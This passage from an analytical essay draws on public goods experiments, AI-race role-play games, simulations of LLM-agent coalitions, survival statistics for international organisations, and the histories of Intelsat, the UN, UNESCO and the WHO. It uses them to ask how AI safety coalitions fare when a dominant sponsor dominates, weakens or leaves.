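| None | 14 | 10.04 | No vote | No vote |
| Gives first and can exclude | 14 | 20.78 | 57.1% | 64.3% |
| Gives first and can reward | 19 | 14.16 | 26.3% | 47.4% |
| Volunteers to give first | 17 | 15.70 | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| Has to give first, in the volunteers' order | 14 | 8.74 | No vote | No vote |
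| Gives last | 18 | 10.88 | 11.1% | 16.7% |

Groups whose leader could exclude members gave about twice as much as groups without a leader and kept this up for all sixteen rounds. Contributions declined in groups with no leader or one who could only reward. Leaders mostly excluded people who had given much less than the leader gave. Being excluded raised a player's next contribution by an estimated 2 tokens, so most of the ten-token difference between groups probably came from the threat of exclusion and the leader's own example.

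Leading by example alone is less reliable. Rivas and Sutter found that contributions rose when players volunteered to go first, but when players in other groups were made to go first in the same order, contributions were no higher than without a leader. Eisenkopf and Koelpin (2021) pooled experiments on leading by example and report that it raises contributions and welfare in most studies. Yu and Kocher (2020) point to several other studies with weak or non-significant effects.

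The leader in Jena had the same payoffs as everyone else, earning 0.4 on every token, so it had little reason to exclude anyone except a free-rider. A company that supplies unreleased models has interests of its own, and could shut out an institute for publishing an embarrassing test result. The experiment supports the claim that the power to exclude members gets more work out of them, but that work could serve a captured coalition as well as a cohesive one. Players also could not bargain over how to divide the proceeds, so these experiments don't test how much an indispensable sponsor would take for itself.

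Güth and colleagues also found that contributions did not differ significantly between groups with one fixed leader and groups whose members took turns leading. This is mildly encouraging for a coalition that wants to rotate its chair, but the laboratory groups passed on the leader's whole role, including any power to exclude, whereas companies in a coalition keep the models they built when the chair changes.

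### When a group loses its leader

None of these experiments removes the leader at random or changes the leader's payoff partway through, which would be the cleanest test of a sponsor's departure. The votes in Jena come closest. Before rounds 17 and 21, most groups that had played with a leader voted on whether to have one for the next four rounds, and a single vote against prevented it. Of the fourteen groups whose leader could exclude members, six kept the leader both times, five kept it once and three rejected it both times.

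The three groups that rejected their leader twice gave the least afterwards, but they had also given the least before the first vote. Poor cooperation may have led them to reject their leader, rather than the rejection reducing cooperation. Contributions also halved, from 10.04 to 4.96, over the last eight rounds in groups that never had a leader, so some decline would probably have happened anyway. Rivas and Sutter nevertheless conclude that groups do worse when they fail to accept a leader. They note that players were more willing to vote for a leader in the second ballot, perhaps because they had just played four rounds without one.

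Cooperation may outlast the institution that first enforced it. Engl and Riedl report that an institution in a public goods experiment still affected people's behaviour after it was removed. Participants had become more willing to cooperate and expected more cooperation from others, even strangers. These expectations would help coalition members who try to carry on without their sponsor. It is much less clear how long the effect would last between governments, because officials change posts and budgets come up for renewal.

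### Groups that make their own rules

The standard theory of self-enforcing coalitions predicts that a few parties will cooperate while the rest benefit from outside. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested whether people would accept such an arrangement. In each of 20 rounds, the four players in a group first said whether they were willing to join a body that would punish any member who did not contribute everything to a shared pot. The body was set up only if all the willing players then agreed to it, and they shared its cost. It could not punish players who stayed out, even though they still got their share of the pot.

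In one version, the payoffs made the body worthwhile with three members, and in the other with only two. Theory predicted bodies of exactly those sizes, but about three-quarters of the bodies that players set up included all four players. When everyone was willing to join, the body went ahead 69% of the time in the first version and 91% in the second. When one or two players stayed out, those rates fell to below 23% and below 38%. Many players rejected an arrangement that would have left them better off, apparently because someone else would benefit without contributing.

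Kosfeld and colleagues compare this with the 2001 American withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty. Australia's environment minister said at the time that he did not think the protocol would succeed without the United States. A Dutch government advisory council later advised against following the Kyoto criteria too strictly, partly because large countries had not ratified the protocol. An AI coalition whose sponsor exempts itself from the rules might similarly lose members that would still gain from following them.

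The comparison is suggestive but inexact. All four players were identical, so the experiment can't show whether a large party's absence does more damage than a small one's. Also, a government that wants to avoid a burdensome commitment can cite another party's absence as the reason, whether or not it minds the unfairness.

The experiment gives more encouraging evidence that groups can learn to set up a working body. By the final rounds, between 70% and 100% of groups had one. By contrast, Güth and colleagues found that only a minority of groups installed a leader, even though groups with leaders did much better. The survey *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* names a lack of opportunities to learn as one of the main barriers to adopting a useful institution, along with its cost and any remaining incentive to free-ride. Governments, however, may get only one or two attempts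 at a charter, and each could take years.

The same survey reports that people tend to cooperate more under rules they have chosen than under rules imposed on them. But it does not recommend choice over imposition, because a significant share of players fail to adopt any rules and often do badly as a result. A sponsor that sets the terms itself could prevent that failure in its coalition, though members might then be less willing to put in effort.

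### From students to governments

The stakes in these experiments are tiny. In Jena, a full set of 25 tokens was worth €1.50 in the rounds that counted for payment, and students took home about €14 on average. Governments pledged millions of dollars at the Network's launch. People can afford to reject an unfair arrangement when it costs them a euro, but a finance ministry might put up with a free-rider if the coalition were still useful.

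The Amsterdam players knew they would play exactly ten rounds and never learned who the others were. Governments expect to deal with each other for decades and know who let them down, which should make cooperation among them easier to sustain. But a new government can disown its predecessor's promises, and the games did not test this, since no player was replaced by someone with different aims.

For these reasons, the size of an effect in the laboratory is a poor guide to its size among states or companies. The direction may carry over when the cause doesn't depend on small stakes or a sense of fairness. The effect of exclusion is the most likely to carry over, because exclusion changes what a member can earn, and in an open-ended relationship that would matter even to a party that cared only about its own payoff. The refusal to tolerate free-riders is less likely to carry over, since it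 depends on people giving up money on principle.

### Role-play exercises about an AI race

Role-play can include governments, companies and elections, but the experimenter loses most of their control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games of a role-play exercise called Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, divided into four teams that represented the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn represented two years. In a turn, each team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort among AI projects, and it could keep either choice secret. A facilitator then decided what happened next, sometimes by rolling dice.

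Players agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games. After a treaty, the facilitator might ask each party privately whether it would comply. Usually at least one defected, and the defector had large AI research resources. This is a bad sign for a coalition that relies on a sponsor, because the party whose compliance matters most was also the one most able to gain by cheating. The facilitators made defection easier or harder depending on how much work the players had put into verification.

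American elections also broke agreements. The game held an election every two turns, and trust between the teams usually fell when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Even strong early action on safety sometimes faded without any open break, as governments moved on to other goals. No team delayed deploying its most advanced system because of safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

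It is hard to judge how far to trust these patterns. They come from the recollections of three facilitators who also designed the game and wrote the paper, and written records exist for only 17 of the 43 games. The designers built the race, the victory conditions and the regular elections into the game. About half the games took place in Britain, so the behaviour of a Republican president partly reflects what players based in Britain expected of one. The games ended in mid-2024, so players could draw only on what governments and companies had done by then.

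The exercise also leaves out the ordinary members of a coalition. Early versions included extra teams, but those without advanced AI research or direct authority over it had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome. This may be realistic for a race between leaders, but it means the games can't show whether several weaker countries could have held an agreement together, as Snidal's argument about small groups would require.

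### Coalitions of language-model agents

Researchers can repeat simulations with AI agents thousands of times. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, ran 2,400 episodes with six agents, two each based on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. The agents formed groups to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, every agent compared its group with the alternatives and chose whether to request a move. One agent could then move. An episode ended when no agent requested a move, or after 30 rounds.

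Guo and colleagues called a result stable if no agent said it would prefer another group or working alone. With a plain prompt that only asked the agents for a preference, 41.8% of episodes were stable. Asking them to reason step by step raised the figure to 58.4%, and a prompt that took them through each group's capabilities, gaps, expected performance and coordination costs raised it to 73.2%. The agents also became more consistent, giving the same answer to a repeated question 86% of the time, up from 64% with the plain prompt.

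This measure relies on stated preferences, whereas the test of a self-enforcing coalition relies on actual payoffs. The paper's formula gives each group a value based on its best skills, subtracts a penalty that rises steeply with group size, and divides the rest equally. With the six agents' published skill scores, each would get between 0.51 and 0.57 by working alone, but no more than 0.20 in any group. Judged by payoffs, the only stable arrangement would therefore be all six working alone. Yet the paper counts as stable an episode in which one agent stopped working alone to join two others, which would have cut its payoff from 0.57 to about 0.04.

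Guo and colleagues acknowledge that agents can form stable groups by consistently preferring worse groups. Their results therefore show how consistently a model follows its stated preferences, but provide little evidence about whether a coalition serves its members. The experiments also had no dominant agent. The agents' scores were close together (0.55 to 0.68 in mathematics, for example), and none had anything the others needed.

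Language models also learn from human writing, which includes a lot of advice about teamwork and textbook accounts of cooperation games. An agent that joins a group because its skills "complement" those of the others may be repeating that advice instead of responding to its payoff. The most successful prompt asked directly about complementary strengths, and stability fell by 7.8 percentage points when Guo and colleagues removed that step. Giving one agent control of an essential input would make the simulation more like a sponsor-led coalition, but the experimenters would still need to check that the agents responded to changes in payoffs and not just in wording.

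## Statistics on why states leave international organisations and which organisations survive

Governments have joined, funded and left international organisations for more than a century, through many elections. Political scientists have counted most of the departures and closures, so they can estimate how often an organisation survives losing a member.

### Counting organisations, exits and deaths

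Most of this research starts from a list of 534 organisations compiled by the Correlates of War project, an academic database on relations between states. An organisation qualifies if it has at least three member states and a permanent secretariat (its own staff and office), and holds a full meeting of members at least once every ten years. It counts as dead once it fails any of these conditions.

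Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization* points out that commentators use "exit" for several things. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, use it for withdrawals, where a state chooses to leave, and for suspensions, where the other members exclude it. They searched news databases and organisations' archives and found 488 exits since 1914, about 80% of them withdrawals. Their book, *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), lists them all. They probably missed some exits from obscure organisations that no newspaper covered.

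Researchers disagree about whether an organisation has died when another takes over its work, as the World Trade Organization took over from its predecessor in 1995. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) counts most such cases as deaths. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) puts them in separate categories, and *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) treats them as survival.

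| Study | Organisations | Period | Deaths include mergers and replacements? | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 | 1815–2015 | Yes | 218 (39%) |
| Debre and Dijkstra | 150, sampled from 534 | 1815–2014 | No | 36 (24%) |
| Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | 532 | 1909–2014 | No | 136 (about 25%) |

The studies agree more closely than they appear to in the last column. Debre and Dijkstra's figure would have been 41% if it had included the 25 organisations in their sample that others replaced or absorbed.

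All three studies use Cox models. These compare each organisation that dies with others that had reached the same age, and estimate how much a given characteristic multiplies the risk of death.

### Why states leave

Withdrawals are rare. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 387 between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations, with no recent increase. The states that leave tend to want different policies from the other members, and they are often losing power. A declining state expects to have less bargaining power later, so it has reason to press its demands now, while a rising state can wait.

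Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in earlier statistical work, which they summarise in their 2024 study, that states left mainly because their preferences diverged from those of other members or because other states had left. Levels of democracy also mattered, but nationalism did not. *Exit from intergovernmental organizations*, a draft paper, notes a weakness in the explanation from preferences, since many states' preferences diverge from those of other members but the states never leave.

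Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mostly as a last resort for changing an organisation. By some calculations, states do not carry out about 90% of their threats to leave. Some of these threats still work. The United States, for example, dropped its threat to leave the Universal Postal Union after obtaining lower postal costs. A sponsor can therefore use its leverage successfully without appearing in a dataset of withdrawals.

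Many states that leave later rejoin. The 2024 study puts the share at 40%, and the 2026 summary puts it at about half. But a return can take decades. South Africa left the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in 1964 and rejoined in 1993, after apartheid. An AI coalition whose sponsor stayed away for even five years would go without it through several generations of models, so the sponsor's return might not help much.

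### Whether other states follow

Most withdrawals involve one state with a grievance against one organisation, and no other states follow. The exception is when the state that leaves is economically or politically powerful. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 2012, eight other states had left by 2017, including France, Belgium and Denmark.

A large member's departure may lead others to leave because it raises their costs and reduces their benefits. In the worked example of research units, four members could carry on without the sponsor but three could not. However, the states that left UNIDO may simply have shared Britain's complaints. Several countries left the International Whaling Commission around the same time because they objected to its limits on whaling, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas do not think they were following a leader.

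A difficult exit can also discourage other members from leaving. Public support for integration rose in other EU countries after the British referendum, as voters watched Britain's long and costly withdrawal. Leaving a voluntary AI coalition is much easier, so one member's exit would do little to deter the rest.

### What happens to the organisation afterwards

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) conclude that withdrawals do not generally kill organisations. They estimate that an organisation's risk of death is about 1.6 times as high in the year after a withdrawal as in other years. This is statistically indistinguishable from no effect, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 6 times, so a large effect is also possible.

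An organisation's risk of dying is about five times as high after a founding member leaves, with a margin from 1.4 to 20. There were 74 such exits, and an average organisation has only a 0.7% chance of dying in any given year, so an effect of that size means that at most about three organisations died earlier than they otherwise would have. Sometimes the same problem leads to both the exit and the organisation's death. The members of OCAM, an organisation of former French colonies, disagreed about its purpose and its relations with France, which seems to explain both why founders left and why it died in 1985.

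The most surprising result is that organisations appear less likely to die after an economically powerful member leaves. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the remaining members may unite, or may adopt reforms that bring the leaver back. But the estimate implies that the risk of death falls to almost zero, which usually means that no organisation in the data died in the year after such an exit. With 100 withdrawals by powerful states and a yearly risk of 0.7%, about 0.7 deaths would be expected even if the exits had no effect, and the chance of seeing none would be about 50%. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report mostly similar results over longer periods, but the one-year estimate is weak evidence that losing a powerful member helps.

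The effect of several members leaving is also unclear. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an earlier draft, argued that an organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leaves. The published version finds no significant effect.

In the 2024 study, only 7% of the organisations that died had ever lost a member through withdrawal. The fact that no member has left may therefore be weak evidence that a coalition will last.

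### Which organisations last

Organisations are most fragile when young. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that those that ended had lasted 23 years on average. Of the 561 in the data, 47 (about 8%) ended within ten years of their founding. Endings also cluster around political upheavals. In the 1980s, 5% of existing organisations ended, compared with 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War.

Larger organisations survived more often. Among the 47 that existed in 1914, those that outlasted the First World War had 14 members on average, compared with 7 for the rest. Size may not be the cause, since successful organisations attract members and failing ones lose them.

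The risk of ending without a successor was about half as high for technical and scientific bodies as for economic ones. Several of the longest-lived bodies set standards for things like post, telecommunications, and weights and measures. These standards were useful to everyone and had few geopolitical consequences. On this evidence, the Network's move from "safety" to "measurement" may help it last, but it could last without doing much about the risks it was set up to address.

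In a study of how organisations are designed, Debre and Dijkstra found that those with more than 50 staff were between a quarter and a ninth as likely to die as smaller ones, depending on the period covered. Only four large organisations in the sample died, including the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. *The Death of Major International Organizations* uses a wider search and finds 21 deaths of major bodies since 1815, but major bodies still died at a lower rate than minor ones.

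Staff can keep an organisation going by brokering compromises, finding new tasks or looking for new donors. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency lobbied other governments to pledge more. But Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge that a large staff may also reflect heavy investment by member states, which could itself explain why the organisation survives.

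The way Debre and Dijkstra collected their data probably exaggerates the effect too. Exact staff numbers were missing for a third of the sample, mostly for organisations that had failed. They recorded an organisation as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff, so a failed organisation with poor records was likely to be counted as small. They also added a few prominent organisations, such as the UN and NATO, that the random draw had missed.

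Most of the flexibility that founders write into treaties, including exit clauses, made no measurable difference to whether an organisation survived. Majority voting was partly an exception, as organisations that used it had a high risk of death in their early years and a lower one later. The distribution of power among members did not predict death either. This is the closest test of whether dependence on one dominant state is dangerous, but it measures power by combining factors such as military spending, steel production and population. These don't show how much a particular organisation depends on a country, which can rank high on all of them while contributing little, or rank low while supplying the one thing the organisation needs.

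The studies disagree about whether outside events cause international organisations to die. Debre and Dijkstra found that wars between members and economic decline did not predict an organisation's death, whereas *What Kills International Organizations?*, a later study covering 1815 to 2016, identifies outside shocks as a leading factor. Debre and Dijkstra argue that shocks mainly kill organisations with few staff. An AI coalition that relies on its members' employees would therefore be more exposed.

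### Organisations that exist but do little

An organisation can keep its secretariat and meet once a decade without achieving anything. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) therefore sorts international economic organisations into those that function, those that have died and "zombies", which continue in name but do very little, and classifies only about half as functioning.

Inactive or "zombie" organisations sometimes recover. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cites Gray's example of the Arab Maghreb Union, which stopped holding meetings in 1994, when Libya refused to take over the rotating presidency, and resumed them in 2012. A rule that counts an organisation as dead after ten inactive years would have misclassified it. She still uses the rule because most organisations that are inactive for that long stay inactive, and because nobody could measure the activity of every organisation over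 two centuries.

Hollowing can eventually produce a zombie, but it can also happen in a busy organisation. A coalition that drops the difficult parts of its mandate and publishes more on the easy parts would score very well on a measure of activity. To detect the change, someone would have to compare the coalition's current work with the purpose its founders stated. Capture is just as hard to see in these data.

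### Who pays, and on what terms

These survival studies contain little evidence about money. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left budgets out because comparing those of nineteenth-century and modern organisations would mean little, and Debre and Dijkstra's models do not include how much each member pays. Neither study can therefore distinguish money that members control together from *earmarked* money, which a donor ties to its own purposes.

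Earmarking can shift control of an organisation without changing any formal rule. Suppose an organisation has a budget of 100, of which 30 comes from general dues and 70 from one donor's earmarked grants. The members can still vote as before, but only on how to spend the 30. If the donor doubles its grants, the organisation looks stronger, but the members decide a smaller share of what it does. They might still accept the money, since the donor may be unwilling to give it on other terms and the work could be useful to them all.

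Losing a large contributor can make an organisation depend more on voluntary funding, as happened at UNIDO. When the United States left in 1996, UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured, and Denmark and Switzerland pledged substantial voluntary contributions on top of their dues. Voluntary money need not be earmarked, but a donor that can choose whether to give is well placed to ask for something in return. The pledges announced at the Network's launch were for one research agenda, so they gave the members no common budget to control.

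### From treaty organisations to AI coalitions

The Network would not qualify for any of these datasets, because its founders issued a mission statement rather than signing a treaty. Many other bodies are missing for similar reasons. In January 2026 the United States announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count only a handful of formal intergovernmental organisations among them. Apart from UN bodies, most of the rest were forums, coalitions, funds and programmes. The statistics therefore leave out the kind of departure from which we could learn most about AI coalitions.

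Informal coalitions are probably more fragile than treaty organisations, because governments do not want to repeat years of treaty negotiations and permanent staff have careers to protect. AI coalitions took little negotiation and have few permanent staff. But their failures might not appear in the statistics for a long time. If the Network never met again, it would still count as alive under the ten-year rule until the mid-2030s.

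The data also have *survivor bias* because they cover only organisations that lasted long enough to be noticed. A group that fell apart before it set up a secretariat was never listed. The figure of 8% for organisations that ended in their first decade therefore omits many early failures, and AI coalitions are still at that early stage. A related problem affects the 2024 study's finding that organisations are more likely to survive when a state that left returns. States can return only to organisations that still exist, so some of that link would appear even if returning did nothing to help them survive.

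The greatest difficulty is that dominant states rarely leave. The 2024 study calls a member powerful if its economy is in the top 20% or the top three in the organisation. In an organisation of 50 states, ten would qualify, and most of them would not resemble a dominant sponsor. The United States is closer to one, but it left only 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that none of them died, but their own cases include the International Tin Council, which the United States left in 1982 and which died in 1990. Even if all 12 had survived, the true death rate could still be one in five.

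Those 12 are also not a random selection, because powerful states tend to stay where they have the most control, as the United States has in the World Bank, where it holds the largest share of votes. They leave bodies where they have less influence, and which presumably depend on them less. Australia's exit from the International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that mined aluminium ore, was one of the few from an organisation that depended heavily on the departing member. Australia mined 30% of the world's bauxite and announced its departure in 1991. Other important members also left, money ran short, and the remaining members dissolved the association.

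## Historical cases in which a dominant sponsor gave up control, weakened or left

The bauxite association broke up soon after Australia announced that it would leave. A sponsor can also hand over power and remain a member, as the United States did at Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States later left UNESCO, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris climate agreement, in some cases more than once. It stayed in CoCom, a Cold War group that restricted exports to communist countries, until the group lost its purpose and ended.

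### How the United States controlled early Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network by itself. Congress set up a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), in 1962 to develop the system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history that recommends a similar arrangement for advanced AI, notes that COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before other countries signed anything. But a global network needed ground stations abroad, as well as radio frequencies allocated by an international body in which each country had one vote. The United States also wanted to win over poorer countries in its contest with the Soviet Union, and imposing a network would have won over fewer of them.

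The founding treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966), dates from August 1964. It gave each signatory a quota, which set its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes. The American quota was 61.0%, followed by Britain's at 8.4% and 6.1% each for France and West Germany. (Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, but the nineteen quotas in the treaty add up to 100% only if it was 61.0%.)

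Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17% in total, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion as they joined. The American share could therefore fall from 61.0% to no lower than about 50.6% (61.0 × 0.83). On ordinary matters, which needed only a majority of votes, the United States could outvote everyone else combined.

Fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed the votes of the United States, the largest member, plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. But if a decision on satellites, budgets, contracts or launches was still stuck after 60 days, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% for the early phases of the programme. The three non-European allies could supply that on their own, so Europe could delay the network but not stop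 it.

European influence was also likely to shrink as membership grew. Once newcomers held their full 17%, the United States could get the extra 12.5% it needed from them, without Europe. The other members could never outvote the United States on an important decision, because they started with only 39% in total.

Forethought reports that the members made most decisions unanimously. That doesn't show they had equal influence, since countries that expect to lose a vote often prefer not to hold one. COMSAT also managed the system day to day. It drafted the budgets, recommended the satellites and chose most contractors, although contracts above $500,000 needed the committee's approval.

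### Why the sponsor agreed to a weaker position

European governments considered threatening to build a rival network, but they knew they lacked the technology. They accepted the American terms in return for a promise to renegotiate. The treaty required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and a conference within three months of the report. It also required that every party have a chance to help set general policy under those arrangements.

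The United States gave up little at the time by making this promise, because all sides expected its lead to shrink and it would probably have lost the influence anyway. In return it got a quick agreement and a majority while the members were making the choices it cared about most. The American government wanted and got satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above one point on the equator and work with cheaper ground stations. The telephone company AT&T had been planning satellites in medium orbits, which would have served mainly rich countries. The network covered the whole world by 1969.

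*Satellite communications*, a London School of Economics thesis on the years 1961 to 1975, argues that the dominant parties could relax their restraints on the technology after 1971 largely because the earlier arrangements had already met their aims. If this is right, Intelsat shows that a sponsor may share power once it has what it wanted. This is less encouraging for members who need something the sponsor does not yet have.

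The interim treaty set January 1970 as a target for the new arrangements but kept the old ones in force until their replacement was ready, so members were under little pressure to finish on time. Talks ran from February 1969 to May 1971, and a compromise from Japan and Australia became the basis for the final draft. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) took effect in February 1973, three years late, and the American majority lasted until then.

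The new treaty still tied votes to use of the system, but it capped each board member's share at 40%. It divided any excess equally among the other members. For example, if COMSAT's use entitled it to 50% of the votes on a board of twenty, the other nineteen members would each gain about half a percentage point. COMSAT would still have to invest according to its full use, even though its votes were capped.

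A substantive decision could then pass in two ways. Four or more board members with two-thirds of the votes could approve it, or all but three members could approve it, whatever their share of the votes. If COMSAT had 40% of the votes, the others could not reach two-thirds without it, but they could still use the second route unless three members sided with COMSAT. To pass a decision by the first route, COMSAT needed another 26.7% of the votes, about twice what it had needed before.

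Management was transferred more slowly. COMSAT kept a management contract for six years after the treaty took effect, and Intelsat's director general did not take over fully until 1979. This gave Intelsat time to build a staff. A member that suddenly has to replace a sponsor's engineers would have a much harder task, regardless of how the charter allocates votes.

It is hard to know how much of this was due to the promise and how much to changes in bargaining power. Europe's technology had improved by 1971, and the United States still wanted partners for its network. If the American lead had grown during the 1960s, the United States might have held the required conference and then refused to agree to anything.

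### Why support for Intelsat had faded by 2001

Under the interim treaty, Intelsat's members had agreed to build a single global system. Levy's *INTELSAT* (1975) describes how politics and technology undermined that arrangement as people came to understand what satellites could do. The 1971 treaty allowed members to set up separate systems. A member planning one for international traffic had to consult the others about technical compatibility and economic harm to Intelsat, but the others could only make recommendations.

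Domestic satellites came first, in Canada in 1972 and the United States in 1974. Regional systems in Europe, the Arab world and South-East Asia followed. American companies applied to compete with Intelsat in 1983, and President Reagan allowed this the next year. In the 1990s, fibre-optic cables took over much of the telephone traffic.

The United States had kept the option of alternative systems open from the beginning. Vizas quotes Senator Frank Church, who argued during the debate on the 1962 law that it should not rule them out. By the mid-1980s, Intelsat had grown from 19 signatories to about 110 members, but the United States, its largest user, was preparing to do without it.

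Intelsat had to charge every user the same rate for the same service. When competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it also had to cut them in poor countries, where they would otherwise have been much higher. Rich countries, however, had less reason to support an organisation whose services they could buy elsewhere. After the Cold War ended, the United States also lost its interest in using satellite services to win over poorer countries. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

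I would not call this a plain failure, and neither does Forethought. Intelsat had done what its founders wanted, and a public body is not obviously the best way to sell satellite capacity in a competitive market. The case is more worrying for a coalition whose purpose never becomes profitable, because Intelsat had customers and revenue when its sponsor lost interest, and most safety work has neither.

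### What a ceiling on contributions does

Intelsat capped its dominant sponsor's votes but not what that sponsor paid. The United Nations, by contrast, caps how much of its regular budget any state has to pay, and gives each state one vote in the General Assembly.

The American share of the UN's regular budget was 39.89% in 1946. The General Assembly lowered the maximum share for any member in stages to a third, 30%, 25% and, in a deal reached in December 2000, 22%. The United States wanted to pay less, but Olof Palme, Sweden's prime minister, also suggested a much lower ceiling in 1985 so that the organisation would rely less on one country. When the ceiling falls, the other members must pay more, and they may not be ready to. The last reduction went through partly because Ted Turner, an American media owner, gave $34 million to cover the first year's gap.

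A ceiling limits the damage if the largest payer leaves, but it does not make that country pay on time. Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), which summarises a report by Congress's research service, puts the 2026 regular budget at $3.45 billion. The American share is about $760 million, and China's 20% share is nearly as large. At the end of September 2026, the United States was $1.31 billion behind on the regular budget and $2.95 billion behind on peacekeeping. Some of the peacekeeping debt exists because the UN charges the United States 26.15% of peacekeeping costs, but a 1994 US law allows it to pay only 25%.

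A more effective rule is Article 19 of the UN Charter, which takes away a country's vote in the General Assembly once its arrears reach two years' contributions. UNN's *The US paid off part of its debt to the UN* reports that the United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget in September 2026, enough to remove the risk of losing its vote in 2027. The timing suggests that the rule had some effect, but a country that wants only to keep its vote can stay almost two years behind indefinitely. An American official had said the month before that payments would depend on UN reforms, so late payment was also a form of leverage.

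A smaller organisation can run into trouble much sooner. The United States is still a member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, but by October 2026 it had paid only a fifth of its €17 million contribution for the year, The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* reports. The organisation was missing a quarter of its budget and had used up an €8 million reserve. Its director-general told staff that it would pause operations in December, including deployments to Syria, where inspectors had found undeclared chemical weapons.

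### UNESCO and a threat that failed

The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, more than once. The Reagan administration withdrew at the end of 1984, complaining of politicisation and poor management, and the agency lost a quarter of its budget. Britain and Singapore left a year later. Britain returned in 1997, the United States in 2003 and Singapore in 2007.

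The next break followed from laws Congress passed in the 1990s, which forbid the US government to fund any UN agency that admits Palestine as a full member. UNESCO's members knew this when they voted 107 to 14 in October 2011 to admit Palestine. The United States stopped paying at once, although the Obama administration wanted to stay in the agency. Two years later the country lost its vote under UNESCO's rule on arrears, and it formally left at the end of 2018, along with Israel.

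This threat was highly credible, since the president could not legally keep paying, but it did not change the members' decision. A sponsor's leverage depends on what members want as well as on what the sponsor supplies, and many members evidently cared more about admitting Palestine than about losing 22% of the budget. An automatic threat also prevents the sponsor from settling for a compromise once members have defied it.

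After the loss of funding, UNESCO planned to spend only $507 million in 2014–15, 22% less than its approved budget of $653 million. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and other governments gave to an emergency fund, which helped for a while but did not replace a regular contributor. The agency cut posts and programmes but kept its broad mandate. While the United States was not a member, the remaining members kept producing agreements, including a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021.

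The Biden administration rejoined UNESCO in July 2023, partly because of concern about Chinese influence. Two years later the Trump administration announced another withdrawal, to take effect on 31 December 2026. By then UNESCO depended less on American money, which it estimated at about 8% of its total resources, because it had found other donors while the United States was away.

### The World Health Organization after the American exit

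The WHO relied on American money and staff. According to *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026) by KFF, an American health policy research group, the United States accounted for 22% of members' compulsory dues, the maximum rate, and 15.6% of all revenue in 2022–23. American experts also worked at WHO headquarters and joined its missions to investigate outbreaks.

President Trump first moved to withdraw the United States from the WHO in 2020, after criticising its handling of COVID-19. Withdrawal takes a year, and President Biden cancelled it in January 2021, before it took effect. Trump gave notice again on 22 January 2025, at the start of his second term, and his administration declared the exit complete exactly a year later. The WHO disputes whether the United States can leave without paying what it owes. The debt is $130.3 million for each of 2024 and 2025, according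 to Health Policy Watch, but the WHO has no obvious way to collect it.

Few governments followed the United States in leaving. UN News (2026) reports that in February 2026 the WHO's board had formal withdrawal notices from the United States and Argentina to consider. The WHO's resources fell much more than its membership. Think Global Health reports that the WHO cut its planned 2026–27 budget by 21%, to $4.2 billion. That figure covers its basic programmes, while KFF's total of $6.2 billion for the same two years also includes emergencies and other special work.

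The WHO also lost more than a fifth of its staff, although accounts differ on when. KFF says almost 3,000 positions were lost in the first half of 2025. Health Policy Watch puts the reduction at only 9.4% by December 2025 and nearly a quarter by mid-2026. The later dates fit better with Dawn's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset*, which reported in February 2026 that 1,241 posts had been lost and another 1,162 staff had left or would leave.

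No single donor replaced the United States. A pledging event in May 2025 raised $210 million, including $80 million from Switzerland and $57 million from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity, but Afripost (2025) put the shortfall at $1.7 billion. Members agreed to pay 20% more in dues. If everyone but the United States pays, dues will come to about 94% of what all members paid before (78% × 1.2). Voluntary money, which made up 83% of revenue in 2024–25, is harder to replace. China has become the largest payer of dues, but Boursorama's *OMS* (2026) places it well outside the top voluntary donors. The 22% ceiling on any one member's share of dues had never applied to voluntary money, so it protected only a small part of the WHO's budget from dependence on a single member.

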